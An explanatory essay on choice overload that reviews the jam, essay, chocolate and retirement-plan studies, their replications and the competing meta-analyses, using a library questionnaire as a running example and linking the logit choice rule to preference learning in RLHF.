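# Choice overload and the problem of asking people what they want

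## What choice overload is and why it matters when asking people what they want

Choice overload is the harm that extra options can cause even when people are free to ignore them: people may choose less often, like their choice less, or regret it more. The idea has old roots in philosophy and psychology, but most of the experiments date from after 2000, when a study with jars of jam made it famous. Researchers still disagree about how common the harm is.

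Choice overload matters outside shops because anyone who wants to learn what people want has to give them something to answer. Preference elicitation is any procedure for learning what people want by asking them or having them choose, such as a customer survey or a ballot. Each procedure presents a choice set, which is the options on offer in one decision, and somebody has to decide how large that set should be.

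Suppose a public library can afford one new service and the staff have thought of 24, including Sunday opening, a tool-lending shelf, a recording booth, and help with tax forms. If they print all 24 on a questionnaire and ask residents which one they want, residents often leave the question blank.

### Why extra options should not hurt

On the standard view, the length of the list cannot be the problem. A resident given a list of 24 services that includes the original six can still pick any of those six, so the best service available is at least as good as before. If the other 18 are useless, the resident can ignore them. In *The Tyranny of Choice*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz (2004) illustrated this assumption by saying that people who do not care about having endless options can ignore the 273 cereals they have never tried.

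Most models of choice in psychology and economics share this assumption, as Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) point out in their review of the experiments, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* Choice overload also breaks a more specific principle, the regularity axiom, under which adding an option to a set never makes any existing option more likely to be chosen. Choosing nothing counts as an existing option, so a longer list should never raise the share of people who choose nothing. An answer that lets people choose nothing or put off the choice is called an opt-out.

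Offering people a second product can make them less likely to take either. Schwartz describes a study that paid people $1.50 for filling out questionnaires and then offered them a metal pen, worth about $2, in place of the money. Three quarters took the pen. Other participants could choose between the money, the same metal pen, and a pair of cheaper felt-tipped pens, and fewer than half of them took any pen at all. The word "overload" is a little misleading here, because only one option was added, and the conflict between two decent pens seems to have been enough to cause the effect.

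The standard view that an added option cannot hurt holds even when reading a long list takes effort. In the usual economic model of costly search, a person who knows the odds of finding something good can ignore the added option. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) finds that an added option can hurt when the searcher doesn't know the odds. In its model, the searcher faces n closed boxes, each containing either a prize worth V or nothing, and opening a box costs c. The searcher chooses the plan that minimizes their worst possible regret, which is how much worse they do than someone who knew what was in the boxes. The worst case is that exactly one box contains a prize, and each added box is another they might open by mistake before finding it.

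When all the boxes take the same effort c to open, the chance that the searcher starts looking at all is (V − c) / (V + (n − 1)c/2) if V is greater than (n + 1)c/2, and zero if V is smaller. In the library example, if a good service is worth ten times the effort of reading one description (V = 10c), a resident starts on a list of six 72% of the time, starts on a list of eighteen 49% of the time, and never starts on a list of 24. Auster and Che treat this as a sensible response to a harder search problem, and their result shows that overload need not be a quirk or a failure of nerve. But the result depends on the searcher guarding against the worst case. If the resident knows the odds, the standard model applies again.

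### How researchers measure the harm

Experimenters have mostly measured choice overload by how satisfied or confident people are with their choice, how much they regret it, whether they put off choosing, and how likely they are to switch to something else afterwards. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 observations covering 7,202 people and found these four measures equally powerful, so researchers could use any one in place of another.

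That is convenient for someone combining studies but less comforting for the library. Staff can at least see and count the blank forms from residents who put off the choice, but they can't tell which ticks came from residents who were unhappy with what they chose. As Scheibehenne and colleagues note, laboratory studies of satisfaction usually require everyone to choose, so their averages include people who would have walked away if they could.

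### Schwartz's argument

Schwartz, in *The Paradox of Choice*, a book also from 2004, turned these findings into a general claim about modern life. He starts with a shopping trip on which he asked for ordinary jeans, had to choose among slim, easy, relaxed, baggy and extra baggy, and ended up trying on nearly everything. He thinks some choice is essential to autonomy and that life without any would be close to unbearable. But as options keep multiplying, he argues, the benefits level off while the harms grow faster, until each addition leaves people less happy than before. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, observe that some such rise and fall must exist if overload does, since people clearly prefer a few options to none. Schwartz's curves are only a sketch, though, and he has no data showing where the turning point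 lies.

He names several drawbacks of having more options. The attractions of each rejected option make the chosen one less appealing. In one experiment he reports, people put a lower price on a magazine subscription when they saw it beside three others than when they saw it alone. A larger choice also makes it easier to imagine having done better, which increases regret, and it raises expectations that the chosen thing then fails to meet. People also get used to what they picked, and the effort of choosing then seems wasted.

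Choice overload affects some people more than others. Schwartz distinguishes maximizers, who want the best option, from satisficers, who stop when they find one that is good enough. The term "satisficer" comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) brought the distinction into psychological research with a questionnaire of thirteen statements, such as "I never settle for second best", which people rate from 1 to 7. Schwartz uses an average above 4 as a rough cutoff for maximizers. High scorers compare more products, take longer to choose, regret more, and report less happiness and more depression.

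These correlations compare different kinds of people. Nobody was given a longer or shorter list, so the comparisons cannot show that more options caused the unhappiness, and unhappy people may well be more inclined to keep looking for something better. Schwartz's other broad evidence is even weaker. The share of Americans calling themselves very happy fell by about 5% over thirty years in which American output more than doubled, but much else changed in that time, and Schwartz himself allows that no single factor explains the decline.

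Even so, the Associated Press was still passing on Schwartz's advice in July 2026, in a story that ABC News ran as *Cut the number of choices you make each day* (2026). He advised people to limit how many choices they make and, if they need a phone, to buy the one that a contented friend has. He added that this does not hold for everyone or everywhere. Car enthusiasts will happily study almost unlimited options, he said, but they "don't feel that way when it comes to buying jam".

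### Feeling worse and choosing worse

Schwartz asks whether having many options makes people worse off. The library needs to know whether a resident's choice from a long list is a worse guide to what they prefer than a choice from a short one. People often confuse these questions, but the two can have different answers.

*Doing Better But Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed students through their last year of study as they looked for work. Those with strong maximizing tendencies got jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than the others', but they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse throughout the search. Pay is only part of what people want from a job, so the study does not prove that the maximizers chose well. Still, an observer who inferred from their choices that they cared about salary would probably have been right, even though they felt worse.

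Tokyo's municipal elections show the opposite case. Before each election, every household gets a pamphlet about the candidates, and officials draw lots to decide who appears on which page, so a place on the front page carries no information about the candidate. In *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, Haruhara (2026) analysed 165 of these elections, with 8,450 candidates, and estimated that appearing on the front page raised the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. Each additional candidate, by making the pamphlet longer, raised that advantage by another 0.322 points, or 8% of the original effect. Nobody asked the voters whether they were content, and they may have been, but chance played a larger part in who won as the number of candidates grew.

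A likely explanation is that voters with a long pamphlet stop reading before the end. The candidates they weigh, called their consideration set, are usually fewer than those on offer. Haruhara did not watch anyone read, so this is an inference, and the advantage of the back page did not grow significantly. The finding is still more persuasive than a laboratory result would be, because voters had the pamphlet at home for days and were under little time pressure.

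Even when the list is short, an answer can be a poor guide to what a resident wants. The resident may be unsure which service they prefer or by how much (preference uncertainty). They may form a preference while filling in the form, based on whatever the question brings to mind (a constructed preference). Or they may have no opinion and tick something to be polite (a non-attitude).

### The logit choice rule

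To say how good a guide choices are, an analyst needs some rule connecting what people prefer with what they pick. The usual one is the logit choice rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(i from C) = exp(b·u_i) / sum over j in C of exp(b·u_j)

Here C is the choice set, and P(i from C) is the probability that the person picks option i from it. The utility u_i measures how much the person values option i, and j runs over every option in the set, including i. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The scale parameter b sets how closely choices follow preferences. At b = 0 the person picks at random, and when b is large they almost always pick the option they value most.

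Suppose a resident is choosing between Sunday opening and the recording booth, and Sunday opening gives them one more unit of utility. If b = 2, the odds in favour of Sunday opening are exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so they choose it 88% of the time. If b = 0.5, they choose it only 62% of the time, although their preferences are the same.

The rule has several names. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes it as the easiest and most widely used model of choice among separate options. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden completed the link to utility in 1974. In Train's account, utility has one part the researcher can describe and another that looks random to the researcher, and the logit formula follows when the random part has a particular bell-like distribution. Economists use the rule to analyse discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people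 choose repeatedly between described options, to estimate how much they value each feature. With only two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. AI researchers call the behaviour it describes Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the rule a justification that seems close to Simon's thinking: it assumes the least about someone who, on average, gets within a fixed distance of the best option. The larger that distance, the lower b is.

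A low winning share doesn't prove that a list was too long. Suppose Sunday opening is one unit better than each of 23 other services, which are all equally good, and b is still 2. Sunday opening now gets 24% of choices, compared with 88% against a single rival. Its share falls because there are more services to choose by mistake, not because people are more confused. People still choose it 7.4 times as often as any other service, so a library with enough replies could easily identify it as the best.

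Under the logit rule, each added service adds a term to the denominator, which lowers the probability of every existing option, including leaving the question blank. If a blank has the same utility for a resident as any one service, it should get one reply in seven with six services and one in 25 with all 24. If blanks instead become more common as the list grows, the rule cannot explain the increase with b and the utilities fixed, so something about how the resident answers has changed.

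### Running the rule backwards

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, and much of it uses this rule in reverse. The system starts with several guesses about a person's utilities and, after the person chooses, gives more weight to the guesses that made that choice likely. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that a resident favours Sunday opening by one unit or the recording booth by one unit. At b = 2, a single tick for Sunday opening raises the probability that the resident favours Sunday opening to 88%.

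The inference depends on having the right value of b. If the true b is 0.5, the same tick justifies a belief of only 62%. It also depends on knowing what the person was choosing between, and getting that wrong is called choice set misspecification. Both problems matter in practice for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs, usually through a reward model that learns to score outputs as people would. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the logit rule is still the standard model of the human judge in RLHF, and b is usually held fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader objection that people depart from their preferences in more ways than random noise can capture. One example is that people leave more blanks when the list is longer.

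Three residents left the library's question blank for different reasons. One read all 24 services and disliked every one. Another liked four of them and could not decide. A third saw the length of the list and turned the page. A system that treated each blank as a deliberate rejection of all 24 services would lower its estimate of how much people want each service, and it would be right only about the first resident.

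## What the first experiments found and whether they could be repeated

*When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, reported the study that made choice overload famous, along with two more that dealt with doubts about the first. Shoppers in the first study seem to have behaved roughly like the resident who saw the length of the list and turned the page.

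### The jam study

Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table at Draeger's, a Californian grocery store that stocked more than 300 jams. Over two Saturdays they put out either 6 or 24 flavours of one brand, switching every hour. Each shopper who stopped got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand, and the researchers counted how many used it.

| | 24 jams | 6 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who passed the table | 242 | 260 |
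| Shoppers who stopped | 145 (60%) | 104 (40%) |
| Shoppers who bought jam | 4 | 31 |
| Buyers as a share of those who stopped | 3% | 30% |
| Buyers as a share of those who passed | 1.7% | 12% |

Most people who retell the study give only the 3% and the 30%, which leave out everyone who walked past, as Harford (2009) did in the newspaper article *Given the choice, how much choice would you like?*. The display affected who stopped, so the 145 people at the large table may have been a different sort of shopper from the 104 at the small one. Counting everyone who passed is fairer, because the hour decided which display they saw. By that count, the small display sold about seven times as well as the large one, compared with eleven times among shoppers who stopped. In an article for the retirement-savings company TIAA (2017), Iyengar herself wrote that the small display was "over six times more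 effective", which is close to the ratio for everyone who passed.

Iyengar and Lepper themselves noted that the large display may have "aroused the curiosity of otherwise uninterested passers-by". If the large table would otherwise have drawn only 40% of passers-by, or about 97 people, and the other 48 who stopped had no intention of buying anything, the four buyers would still be only 4% of the 97. Idle curiosity therefore explains very little of the gap.

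Their other doubt, which is harder to dismiss, is that the small display may have sold more because it worked as a recommendation. Regular customers knew the store sold hundreds of jams, so six jars alone on a table could look like someone's pick of the best. The small display could then have sold more even if the large one overwhelmed nobody.

Popular accounts also leave out some details that affect how widely the result applies. Iyengar and Lepper removed the most common flavours so that few shoppers would arrive already knowing what they wanted. The study therefore tested how people choose among unfamiliar things. Shoppers tasted fewer than two jams on average at either table, so tasting can't have tired them. If the large display put them off, it must have been because of how it looked.

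Every buyer had to fetch the jar from a shelf that held the full range, so a shopper who had seen six jams at the table still had to face all the others before paying. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, Scheibehenne (2008) points out that the usual interpretation has to assume shoppers decided whether to buy while standing at the table and did not think again at the shelf. Iyengar and Lepper did not record which flavours people bought, so nobody can check this assumption for the original study.

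### The essay and chocolate studies

For their next study, Iyengar and Lepper offered 197 students extra credit for writing an essay and gave each a list of either 6 or 30 topics. This dealt with both doubts. Every student received a list, so curiosity did not determine who saw the options, and students with six topics could not see a larger selection from which the best might have been picked. Of the students with six topics, 74% wrote the essay, compared with 60% of those with 30.

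The students with the short list also wrote better essays. This is a little surprising, because a larger share of them wrote one, and one might expect the extra writers to be less keen. But with fewer than 200 students, the 14-percentage-point gap in the share who wrote is only about twice its standard error, the amount such a gap typically varies by chance. The essay result is much smaller and much less certain than the jam result.

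It is also the closest of the three to the library's questionnaire, because everyone gets the list, nobody pays anything, and people can always choose to do nothing.

The chocolate study took place in a laboratory. Participants chose one Godiva chocolate from either 6 or 30, said how they felt about choosing, then ate the chocolate and rated it. People choosing from 30 enjoyed the process more but found it harder and more frustrating. They then liked their chocolate less, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among those who chose from 6. At the end, participants could take their payment in money or as a box of chocolates. Of the 67 people in the two groups, roughly 16 in the small-set group (48%) and 4 in the large-set group (12%) took the chocolates.

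Again, participants had not selected themselves by stopping at a table. Everyone also had to choose a chocolate, so the study could detect dissatisfaction that a count of buyers would miss. Together, the studies made a good case because the same pattern appeared in a shop, a classroom and a laboratory, with different measures each time.

### Retirement plans

People might try harder when more is at stake than in buying jam or chocolate. *How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003) looked for the same effect in 401(k) plans, the American workplace pensions into which employees pay part of their wages before tax. Sethi-Iyengar is the Iyengar of the jam study. Employees have to decide whether to join a plan and which investment funds to use. The investment company Vanguard supplied 2001 records on 793,794 employees in 647 plans, which offered between 2 and 59 funds.

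Employees were less likely to join plans that offered more funds. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds, after adjusting for factors such as pay, age, sex, time with the employer, neighbourhood wealth, and how generously the employer matched contributions. With these factors at their average values, the researchers estimated that 75% of employees would join a plan with two funds and about 60% would join one with 59.

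Most of the plans offered between 10 and 30 funds, and estimated participation was only 3 or 4 points lower at the top of that range than at the bottom. The range from 75% to 60% therefore makes the effect look bigger than it would be for most employers. Ten extra funds were associated with about the same fall in participation as a cut of ten percentage points in the employer's match, say from 60 cents per dollar to 50. This effect is small compared with the jam result, but it still matters because people who stay out of a pension plan can lose a good deal of money.

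The study's main weakness, however, is that nobody assigned the menus at random. An employer who keeps the menu short may also explain the plan better or enrol new staff automatically, and the adjustments account for neither. The large number of employees does not help much, because everyone in a plan saw the same menu. The comparison is therefore between 647 plans, only a few of which had more than 30 funds.

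Sethi-Iyengar and her colleagues also had no record of how many funds each plan offered, so they counted the funds that at least one employee used. They argue that any error would work against their finding, and their reasoning seems right. When few people join a plan, some funds go unused, so the plans with the lowest participation would appear to offer fewer funds than they did. The error is probably small anyway, because the plans had an average of 1,486 employees each.

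In a companion analysis, *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, Huberman and Jiang (2006) found that people who joined a plan typically used three or four funds, however many it offered. These participants apparently coped with a long menu by ignoring most of it. If long menus do harm, they do it earlier, to people who never join.

*Choice and Other Determinants of Employee Contributions to Defined Contribution Plans* (2004) used a 1992 survey of older Americans to compare people who could choose their investments with people who could not. Those who could choose contributed substantially more. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because this study compared some choice with none rather than a lot of choice with a little. These data were not randomised either.

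### Attempts to repeat the results

Scheibehenne wanted to find out what caused choice overload, not to debunk it, so he needed an experiment in which it reliably appeared. He began by copying the jam study as closely as he could. He used an upscale Berlin grocery with about 280 jams, a brand with unusual flavours, displays of 6 and 24 jams that alternated hourly over two Saturdays, and discount coupons. He counted all 504 shoppers who stopped at the table, so his percentages could be compared with the 3% and 30% in the original study.

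Of the shoppers who saw the large display, 32% used their coupon. Of those who saw the small one, 33% did.

A failure to find an effect means little if the study was too small to find it, but this one had twice as many participants as the original. Scheibehenne calculated that if the effect were as large as in California, his study would have detected it more than 99 times in 100. It would have detected an effect less than half that size about 95 times in 100. His measure was also sensitive enough to register something else: 46% of shoppers used a coupon worth one euro, and 24% used one worth half a euro. (He changed the value between Saturdays, so some of that difference may be due to the day.)

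Both of Scheibehenne's displays in Berlin sold at about the same rate as the small display in California, so any explanation has to account for the low rate of 3% at the Californian table with 24 jams. The large display in Berlin also did not draw a bigger crowd. Each display was out for eight hours in total, and 239 people stopped at the large one, compared with 265 at the small one.

Scheibehenne considered several explanations. He had lined his jars up neatly, but Iyengar told him that hers had been somewhat disordered, which can make a selection look larger than it is. He doubted that the neat arrangement could eliminate the effect completely. His shop was also in the city centre and full of tourists on a Saturday, and tourists may enjoy looking at 24 jams more than people who want to finish their shopping do.

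To avoid the tourists, he ran another study at an organic grocery in a residential area, with displays of 3 or 12 Spanish red wines. Among the 280 customers who stopped, 38% of those at the large display bought a bottle, compared with 35% at the small one. He admits that twelve wines may not be enough to overload anyone. As in the Berlin jam study, the shop's cashiers recorded what people bought, so he could examine the full-shelf problem. Of the 48 buyers who had seen only three wines at the table, 30 bought a wine that had not been there. In the jam study, 19% of the buyers from the small display chose a jam that had not been on the table. So a fair number of people decided at the full shelf, and it did not put them off buying.

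Scheibehenne's most worrying suggestion is that the small display in the original experiment may have sold more because its six jams were better. Like Iyengar and Lepper, he had asked students to rate the flavours by name and then chose two that they liked, two that they disliked and two in between. The ratings were nearly useless. The two flavours that students liked least were among those that shoppers tasted and bought most, and the best-rated flavour in the small set was the one that shoppers tasted least. If the Californian ratings were as poor, the original six could by bad luck have been the best jams of the 24. Scheibehenne had no access to those ratings, so this remains only a possibility.

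Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009), in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, tested that idea by deliberately making the short list better. Students in Berlin chose between cash and a more valuable restaurant coupon, to be won in a lottery, after seeing a list of either 30 restaurants or 5. The short list contained the restaurant of each cuisine that was most popular among people who had seen the long one. The coupon was chosen by 12 of the 40 students with the short list and 14 of the 40 with the long list, so a better small set was not enough to produce the effect, at least with restaurants.

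They also gave people a euro and a list of charities and let them donate it or keep it. With well-known charities, 25 of 30 people donated when the list had two names and 28 of 30 when it had thirty. With obscure ones, 19 of 29 donated from a list of five and 20 of 28 from a list of forty. Of the factors they tested in these experiments and in another with music, only having to justify the choice made overload more likely.

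The chocolate study also failed to replicate. Scheibehenne repeated it with jelly beans, giving 66 people a choice of 6 or 30. He used five different small sets, which together covered all 30 flavours, so that the result would not depend on which six he happened to pick. People choosing from 30 again found it harder, more frustrating and more enjoyable, as Iyengar and Lepper had reported. But they were no less satisfied with the bean they ate (6.7 out of 9, against 6.2 for the small set), and slightly more of them walked up three floors afterwards to collect a free box, 26 against 21. The study had a better than 80% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones.

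Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which Rainer Greifeneder used exotic chocolates, again in sets of 6 or 30, with 80 participants. He also found no significant difference, and the small difference he did find favoured the larger set. His study addresses the possible objection that jelly beans, unlike Godiva chocolates, put too little at stake.

The jelly-bean result suggests that part of the original finding is real, since large sets do seem to make choosing feel harder. But this difficulty did not again lead fewer people to choose or make people like their choice less.

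Later researchers have mostly tested the idea in new settings. Moser, Phelan and colleagues (2017), in *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate*, built an online shop and let 611 people choose a chocolate bar from a set of 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72, with a one-in-ten chance of receiving it. They used Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny, and concluded that the size of the set probably made little or no difference to satisfaction. But their smallest set was twice the size of the original small one, so they could not have detected an effect between 6 and 12 options. They also questioned only people who had completed a choice, so they could not tell whether a long page might have driven other shoppers away.

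In 2024, Long and colleagues published a large field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which, according to UCLA Anderson Review, online shoppers showed choice overload. The experiment did not repeat the jam study, but it makes it hard to argue that the whole effect was a chance result from two Saturdays in California.

Scheibehenne told Harford that if someone ran one of these studies tomorrow, "the most probable result would be no effect". This fits the near-zero average effect he and his colleagues found when they pooled 50 experiments. But results varied too much between experiments for the average to predict reliably what any particular one would find.

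### What a designer can conclude

The Californian and Berlin studies used the same numbers of jams but got opposite results, so the number of options can't determine the result by itself. Neither study alone gives a librarian good grounds to cut the list of 24 services to six, as the Californian result suggests, or to print all 24, as the Berlin result suggests.

Shortening the list also leaves out some residents' favourite services, an effect none of these experiments measured. Suppose residents' favourites are spread evenly over the 24 services, and a long list reduces responses as much as the essay study would suggest. Of every 100 residents, 60 answer the long form, and all of them can tick their favourite. With a short form listing six services, 74 answer, but only about 18 or 19 of them find their favourite on it. The library gets more forms back with the short list but learns fewer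 residents' favourites. The short list would do better if most residents wanted one of a few obvious services and the staff already knew which, but then the staff would have little need for the questionnaire.

The safest course is to try both lengths on a small scale, using lessons from the disputes over the jam study. The library should hand out the two versions at random and calculate its percentages from everyone who received a form, since a long list may affect who returns it. It should also print several short versions, each with a different set of six services. Otherwise the short list might do well only because the staff happened to pick the six most popular services.

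The library would need about 30 forms of each length to detect an effect as large as the one in California. If the long list only raised the share of blank forms from 30% to 40%, the library would need about 350 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

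## Predicting when many options will do harm

Testing both lengths of the questionnaire would take the library several weeks and a few hundred forms, so it would help to know beforehand whether 24 services are likely to put residents off. Researchers have tried to work this out with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, but the two main ones reached opposite conclusions.

### Two ways of pooling the experiments

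Scheibehenne and colleagues gathered 63 comparisons from 50 randomised experiments with 5,036 participants, many of them unpublished. On average, the short list had seven options and the long one had 34. To compare results for jams, pens and dating partners, they converted each result to an effect size, d. This is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A positive d means the longer list did harm. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The Californian jam study has a d of 0.77, and the Berlin repeat has a d of 0.02.

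They assumed that the result of each experiment has three parts:

d_i = D + u_i + e_i

D is the average true effect. The second part, u_i, is how far the true effect in experiment i differs from that average because of the experiment's products, people or setting. The last part, e_i, is the chance error from testing a limited number of people. The estimate of D was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

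The estimated variance of u_i was 0.12, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one experiment in six has a true harm larger than 0.37, and about one in six has a true benefit larger than 0.33. So an average of zero is compatible with harm in some settings and benefit in others. But much of the spread came from a few extreme results. When Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero, and the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 68% to 22%.

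They also looked for features that predicted the result. People who knew the products well, or already knew what they liked, did better with more options, and d was 0.50 lower for them. d was 0.27 higher in journal results than in unpublished ones, and it fell by about 0.05 with each later year. The length of the long list, the country, and whether the choice was real or hypothetical made no detectable difference.

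Chernev and colleagues asked whether the harm from having many options depends on four factors: the difficulty of the task, the complexity of the choice set, preference uncertainty, and the person's goal. They found that each factor made a reliable difference, and that once they took all four into account, longer lists did significant harm overall.

### The four factors

Task difficulty covers how the question is set up, apart from the merits of the options. In *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) include the number of facts given about each option, the time allowed, the layout, and whether people must justify their choice. A library form that gives the cost, hours and location of every service is harder to answer than one that gives only names.

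Choice set complexity is high when several options are attractive, none is clearly best, and their strengths are of different kinds. It is easy to compare opening the library for four hours on Sunday with opening it for six, but harder to compare Sunday opening with a recording booth, because the two have no scale in common. Misuraca and colleagues report that adding attractive options made people less satisfied and less likely to decide, while adding unattractive ones had the opposite effect. So adding 18 good services to the library's original six could do more harm than adding 18 poor ones.

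Preference uncertainty depends on the person answering. Someone who already wants dark chocolate with nuts is more likely to find it in a bigger shop, and can skip everything else. A familiar label may also let people skip most of a list. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment with 6 or 24 mobile phones in which overload appeared only when the phones carried no brand names.

The fourth factor, the decision goal, covers what the person is trying to do and how much they want to save effort. A long list does little harm to someone who is only browsing, because they do not have to give anything up, but someone who must pick one option has to weigh it against the others.

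Several experiments in the collection of Scheibehenne and colleagues tested the same two list lengths with one of these factors low and then high.

| Factor | Experiment | List lengths | d, factor low | d, factor high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Pencils that differed in one feature or in six | 6 and 30 | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| Task difficulty | MP3 players with four features listed or nine | 6 and 30 | −0.28 | 0.54 |
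| Task difficulty | Chocolates, without or with time pressure | 6 and 30 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Preference uncertainty | Chocolates, for people with or without an ideal in mind | 4 and 16 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Preference uncertainty | Coffee, for people familiar or unfamiliar with it | 5 and 50 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Decision goal | Jelly beans, deciding whether to buy before or after picking one | 10 and 50 | −0.67 | 0.22 |

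In every row the longer list did worse when the factor was high, and in four of the six it went from helping to doing harm. The jelly-bean result is a little surprising, because both groups took the same two steps in a different order. People who first decide whether to buy probably judge the selection as a whole, which looks better when it is large, while people who first pick a favourite have to compare it with close rivals.

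These experiments are small. The time-pressure study had only 21 people in each condition, so the true effect could easily be 0.3 rather than the 1.21 it found. The table also omits Schwartz's maximizers. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite four studies that could not establish that long lists are especially bad for maximizers, even though maximizers seem the most likely people to suffer from them.

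### Why the two analyses disagree

Averaging the two chocolate results for people with and without an ideal in mind gives 0.18, which describes neither group. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman made this objection in a 2010 comment on the first meta-analysis. If researchers run some conditions in which they expect harm and others in which they expect benefit, the overall average mostly reflects how many of each they ran.

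Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, answered that most of the experiments had only tested whether list length had an effect. They had first left out the conditions with people who had settled preferences or were under time pressure, but restored them at the request of the reviewers, one of whom had co-written the comment. Without these conditions, the average effect was 0.04. When they also removed their own experiments, it rose to 0.14, but the confidence interval still included zero.

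They also found a gap in their critics' reasoning. People with settled preferences benefit from longer lists, but it does not follow that longer lists harm people without such preferences. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, participants had no strong preferences or expertise, and longer lists still did not reliably harm them. The researchers worried that if supporters added a new condition after every failure, the hypothesis would become a "moving goalpost".

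Opposite results that cancel out therefore explain only part of the disagreement. The rest comes from asking different questions. An overall average predicts the effect of a list drawn at random from those that experimenters happened to use, but librarians don't choose their lists that way. If the experiments behind them are sound, the four factors are more useful, because they help identify which lists are risky.

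Results from the same paper, or from the same participants, tend to resemble each other, so five results from one laboratory are weaker evidence than five from separate ones. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) accounted for this, which earlier analyses had not fully done. It found that the harm varied substantially with the four factors and with what researchers measured, and that some of these influences may depend on one another.

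Lindkvist and Luke (2022), in *Set Size and Donation Behavior*, explain that when the factors are low, a longer list helps on some measures and merely does no harm on others. Results for putting off the choice varied far more than results for the other measures, so the pooled experiments do not show clearly when a long list will make people defer. This is a problem for the library, which most wants to predict blank forms. The variation also makes it harder to accept the earlier conclusion that researchers can swap one measure of overload for another.

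### Results that nobody published

A meta-analysis can go wrong if researchers publish only the studies that worked. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers publish only significant results in the expected direction, the published effects will average about 0.77 standard deviations even when the true effect is zero.

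Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, describes a tool that he and his colleagues developed to check whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant results, based on their p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when this is below 0.05. Significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect, but bunch near zero when there is one. With 20 people in each group and a true effect of 0.91, about 71% of the significant p-values should be below 0.01.

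Simonsohn and two colleagues applied this test to the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues had pooled, separating the results that showed harm from those that showed benefit. Of the 13 significant results showing harm, only two had p-values below 0.01, about as many as an even spread would give. Of the seven significant results showing benefit, four had p-values below 0.01. According to Lindkvist and Luke's summary, the results showing overload lacked evidential value when taken together.

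This does not show that overload is a myth. The test used only thirteen p-values. The estimated harm was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include effects that would matter. The test also tends to understate an effect if researchers keep reanalysing their data until the p-value falls just below 0.05. Critics writing for a statistics journal have since objected to four properties of the method. Simonsohn largely accepts that it can have them but denies that they matter in practice. The dispute is about the method in general, not choice overload.

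Selective publication could still distort the larger collection of experiments that Chernev and colleagues analysed. If researchers were more likely to publish an experiment when time pressure or unfamiliar products produced the harm they expected, the four factors would seem to matter more than they do.

One protection is preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Lindkvist and Luke preregistered an online study of 501 people. They gave each person a 25 pence bonus to keep or donate to one of the charities on the screen, and varied the number of charities from 2 to 80. Overall, 63% donated. The length of the list made no meaningful difference, even for people whose ratings of five charitable causes suggested they were unsure what they preferred.

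The charities were all fairly obscure, so few people could have had a favourite beforehand, and everyone had to scroll through the whole list. But each charity was listed with its cause, such as animal welfare, which made the list easier to scan. People who want to give away 25 pence may also be content with any respectable charity. Preference uncertainty was not enough to cause harm here, but it might have been enough if the form had been harder.

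### A curve whose peak moves

The rise and fall that Schwartz sketched would fit the mixed results, but when Scheibehenne and colleagues fitted a single such curve to their data, it accounted for only 2% of the variation. Zhang and Xu explain that the pattern may still hold but peak at different numbers of options for different people and tasks, so no single curve fits everyone.

Suppose a resident's satisfaction with a list of n services is

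U(n) = 3 ln n − c·n

The first term is the better chance of finding something suitable. Because it uses the natural logarithm, ln, each extra service adds less than the one before. The second term is the burden of dealing with the list, and c is the burden of each service. Satisfaction peaks where the benefit of one more service equals its burden, at n = 3/c. That is 12 services for a resident who finds the descriptions tiring (c = 0.25) and 24 for one who finds them half as tiring (c = 0.125).

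| Services on the list | Satisfaction when c = 0.25 | Satisfaction when c = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.88 | 4.63 |
| 12 | 4.45 | 5.95 |
| 24 | 3.53 | 6.53 |

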